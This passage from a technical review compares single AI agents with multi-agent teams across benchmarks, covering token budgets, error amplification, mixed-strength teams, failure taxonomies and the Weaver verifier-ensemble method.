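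Records of individual runs help to explain the contrast. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks in the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup took only one step and every worker could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. Working in parallel also couldn't save time, because the steps had to happen in order.

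Financial research is easier to divide among agents. A single agent searched for news of a merger, then for company filings, and finished before it had covered enough. The workers in a team could each research a different aspect at the same time. A single agent might also have covered more with 28 turns instead of 7, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A good single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination stays the same. The software repairs show the pattern:

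| SWE-bench Verified | Alone | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Three models below 45% alone | 20% | 37% |
| Six models above 45% alone | 68% | 58% |

Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Each model attempted only 20 tasks, so the models with high solo scores were probably a little lucky and would tend to do worse on any second attempt. A low solo score doesn't guarantee that a model will do better in a team, either. On Terminal-Bench, the six models with solo scores below 45% averaged 24% both alone and in centralised teams.

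The statistical evidence for the threshold has also weakened. The first version calculated it from the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. In the latest version, that interaction is no longer significant once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105). The single agent's score alone is still a significant predictor (p = 0.004). With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high baseline from the other differences between PlanCraft and financial research.

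A second finding, that teams lose more performance on tasks with many tools, has weakened further. Its estimated effect shrank from −0.330 to −0.096 in standardised units, and it is not significant under the stricter test (p = 0.205). The direction of the effect is also unclear. In the first version's worked example with 16 tools, this term lowers the single agent's predicted score by 2.46 and the hybrid team's by only 0.39. On Workbench, the benchmark with 16 tools, the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent.

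Kim and colleagues combined these effects in a formula that predicts a system's score. In cross-validation it explained 51% of the variation in the first version and 37% in the latest. They report that it picks the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models that they tested with BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team, the formula's choice |
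|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The gains fit the idea of a threshold, since GPT-5.2 had the highest score alone and gained the least. But the "best team" was chosen from four after the results were known, so all three gains look larger than a user could expect.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Teams lose reasoning capacity because every message uses part of the token budget. If a single agent and a centralised team really had 4,800 tokens each, the single agent could spend about 670 on each of its 7.2 turns and the team about 170 on each of its 27.7. Adding agents leaves even fewer tokens per turn. In the study, the number of turns grew in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so going from three agents to six almost triples the number of turns.

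Kim and colleagues conclude that three or four agents is the practical limit under a fixed budget. Their test of larger teams is less clear, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. That is not necessarily the best team size, because customers pay for total tokens, which kept rising as teams grew.

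The clearest evidence on divided budgets comes from Tran and Kiela's equal-token comparison, which included five team designs. The table averages results for four models on two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
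| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

With 100 tokens, neither the single model nor the team could reason usefully. With more tokens, the single model led by up to 3 points, but the lead almost disappeared at 10,000, probably because every member of the team had enough tokens. Dividing a budget seems to hurt performance most when the budget is tight.

The limits were maximums, and the single model often stayed well below them. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 to 286 tokens when it worked alone and 483 to 565 in a team whose members worked in sequence. The averages varied with which of the two got the question right. The single model tended to outperform the team with about half as much visible reasoning.

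### Compressing context into messages

Teams can also lose information, because each agent sees only what the others choose to pass on. Tran and Kiela formalise this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model has read and worked out, and M the messages that another agent receives instead. If M is made only from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has C could always write the same messages, look only at those and answer as the team would. Its best possible answer therefore can't be less accurate than the team's.

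The argument depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the single model makes full use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single model. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single model generally kept its lead. A team seems to help most when misleading text is hard to tell from relevant text.

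The second condition is that the messages contain nothing from outside C. Tran and Kiela's models had no tools, so the condition held. It does not hold when workers search the web and bring back documents the single agent never read, which may be why teams did so well on financial research.

Information can also disappear at the final step. In the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions. On 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. Only the team was right on 72 questions, and on 9 of those the single model had dropped the right answer in the same way.

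### What "error amplification" counts

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent in the paper's first version failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. The latest version of the paper separates two measures.

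The *task-level* measure compares failure rates:

amplification = share of tasks the team fails / share the single agent fails

The first version's averages give a ratio of 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues give a general range of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the *trace-level* measure, which uses the tokens in the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent agents send no messages, so they can't misread one another's, but they can repeat the same mistake with nothing to correct it.

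A team can have a high trace-level figure and still make fewer mistakes than a single agent. Teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The benefit depended on the kind of error:

| Error rate | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
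| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The hybrid team's extra message channel created more opportunities for error. Its coordination failure rate was 12.4%, and its numerical errors rose to 26.4%.

The comparison may overstate the need for central review, because the independent agents didn't vote. A majority vote over several separate attempts would be a stronger uniform baseline and would need no messages between agents.

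### Teams of stronger and weaker models

One experiment in the study did mix models. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company:

| Team | GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, strong model throughout | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| Centralised, strong orchestrator and weak workers | 19% | 37% | 18% |
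| Centralised, weak orchestrator and strong workers | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| Decentralised, three strong | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Decentralised, two strong and one weak | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Decentralised, one strong and two weak | 51% | 48% | 37% |

Mixing strong and weaker models lowered the score of every centralised team. In all three families, using the strong model for the workers was slightly better than using it as the orchestrator. In decentralised teams, five of the six mixtures scored higher than three strong models, but by at most 6 points. Each score is based on 100 tasks, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

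The Claude results are uncertain for another reason. A chart in the same paper puts the centralised team of Sonnet 4.5 models at 32%, not 43%. With that baseline, the team with a weak orchestrator would be 10 points better instead of 1 point worse.

For a buyer, the most useful result may be that one GPT-5 agent with two GPT-5 nano agents scored 51%, about the same as three GPT-5 agents. The mixed team should be cheaper to run.

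The only team that combined models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5 workers, scored 17%, 20 points below the all-Gemini team. But Kim and colleagues did not adapt the prompts to each model, and none of these orchestrators was trained to delegate, unlike Sakana Fugu's. The other mixtures combined models that differed mainly in strength, so their results don't cover specialists with different skills or models whose errors are weakly correlated.

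### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, sorts the failures of teams of models into 14 kinds. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it draws on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven software frameworks and groups the failures under poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. An earlier version covered 150 tasks in five frameworks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Experts built the list by reading the records of runs. A language model then applied the labels at scale (*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, 2026), and it may have mislabelled some runs.

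*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this taxonomy to its own agents' runs. The agents checked none or only part of their work in 8.2% of cases, checked it wrongly in another 9.1%, and stopped too early in 6.2%. Checking problems therefore account for 17.3%, or 23.5% if stopping early is included.

Several of the larger failure categories could affect a single agent just as easily. Agents repeated steps in 15.7% of cases and acted against their own reasoning in 13.2%. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up only 2.7%. Losses from compressed messages could still be larger, since an agent can leave out a detail without anyone recognising that it mattered.

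The share of failures attributed to missing checks probably understates what good checking could do, because a final check might also catch errors that began with a misunderstood instruction or a repeated step. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and so gave a confident probability without good grounds. In another case, agents that criticised one another's forecasts talked a minority out of the right view, so more discussion between agents does not replace an independent check.

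### When a check is exact

Some tasks have a reliable check that takes little compute, such as a test suite for code, or the program Lean for formal proofs. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, ten independent attempts include at least one right answer 97% of the time, and an exact check will find it.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) report in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, can match the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and even GPT-4o, on two sets of mathematics problems if a perfect verifier chooses among its answers.

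Without an exact check, extra attempts help much less. Suppose a system keeps trying until a check accepts an answer, and the check accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If each attempt is right with probability p, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Chance that one attempt is right | Check accepts 2% of wrong answers | Check accepts 20% of wrong answers |
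|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 83% |
| 30% | 96% | 68% |
| 5% | 72% | 21% |

More attempts can't raise these figures. A lax check does the most damage on hard tasks, where wrong answers outnumber right ones. Delegating hard work to a cheap model is therefore much safer in programming than in a field like legal research, where checking an answer may take an expert almost as long as writing one. Even in programming, a test suite can miss faults that nobody anticipated.

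### Weaver: many imperfect judges

Where no exact check exists, a system can use other models to judge the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the remaining loss the *generation-verification gap*, which is the share of questions for which at least one generated answer was right minus the share for which the system chose a right one. This gap was 31 percentage points in Rozza and colleagues' simple vote among nine small models.

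The Weaver system combines up to 33 judges, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some are language models instructed to grade answers, and others are *reward models*, which are trained to score them. The judges' success rates differ by as much as 37.5 points, so a plain average gives bad judges too much influence. With plenty of answers already marked right or wrong, weighting the judges by reliability beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. But marked answers are expensive, and with only 1% as many, the weighted system's accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

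Weaver gets around this much as Rozza and colleagues' weighted vote did, by estimating reliability mostly from agreement:

1. It converts every score into a verdict of right or wrong and discards the least reliable judges.
2. It uses a small marked sample, typically 5 to 10 questions, to estimate what share of the answers is right.
3. It finds the accuracy for each judge that best explains how often each pair agrees.
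4. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each answer is right and picks the answer with the highest one.

A simplified example shows how the third step can work. Suppose half the answers are right, each judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong ones, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies a and b then agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so

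2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose judges A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If a is judge A's accuracy, (2a − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Provided the judges do better than chance, A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%. In a weighted vote like Rozza and colleagues', A's vote has a weight of 2.2, B's 1.4 and C's 0.4.

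The independence assumption is the weak point, because Weaver could take agreement between judges with correlated errors as a sign of accuracy.

With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on tests of reasoning and mathematics, close to OpenAI's o3-mini, for which the paper gives 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another. Weaver beat a majority vote among the answers by 13.5% and a plain average of the judges' scores by 17.1%. These figures imply that averaging the judges' scores without weighting them did worse than a majority vote, which uses no judges.

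The methods in this comparison used very different amounts of compute. A majority vote needs no judges, while 33 judges reading 20 answers to one question make 660 judgements. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that improving on a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much inference compute per question. A fairer uniform alternative would use the same amount of compute for a larger model, or for repeated judgements by the best single judge.

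To reduce this computation, they trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept at least 98% of the accuracy gain and used up to 99.97% less compute for checking. The saving applies only after training, because a developer must first run the full set of judges to produce the scores the small model learns from. The developer may have to do this again for a very different kind of task.
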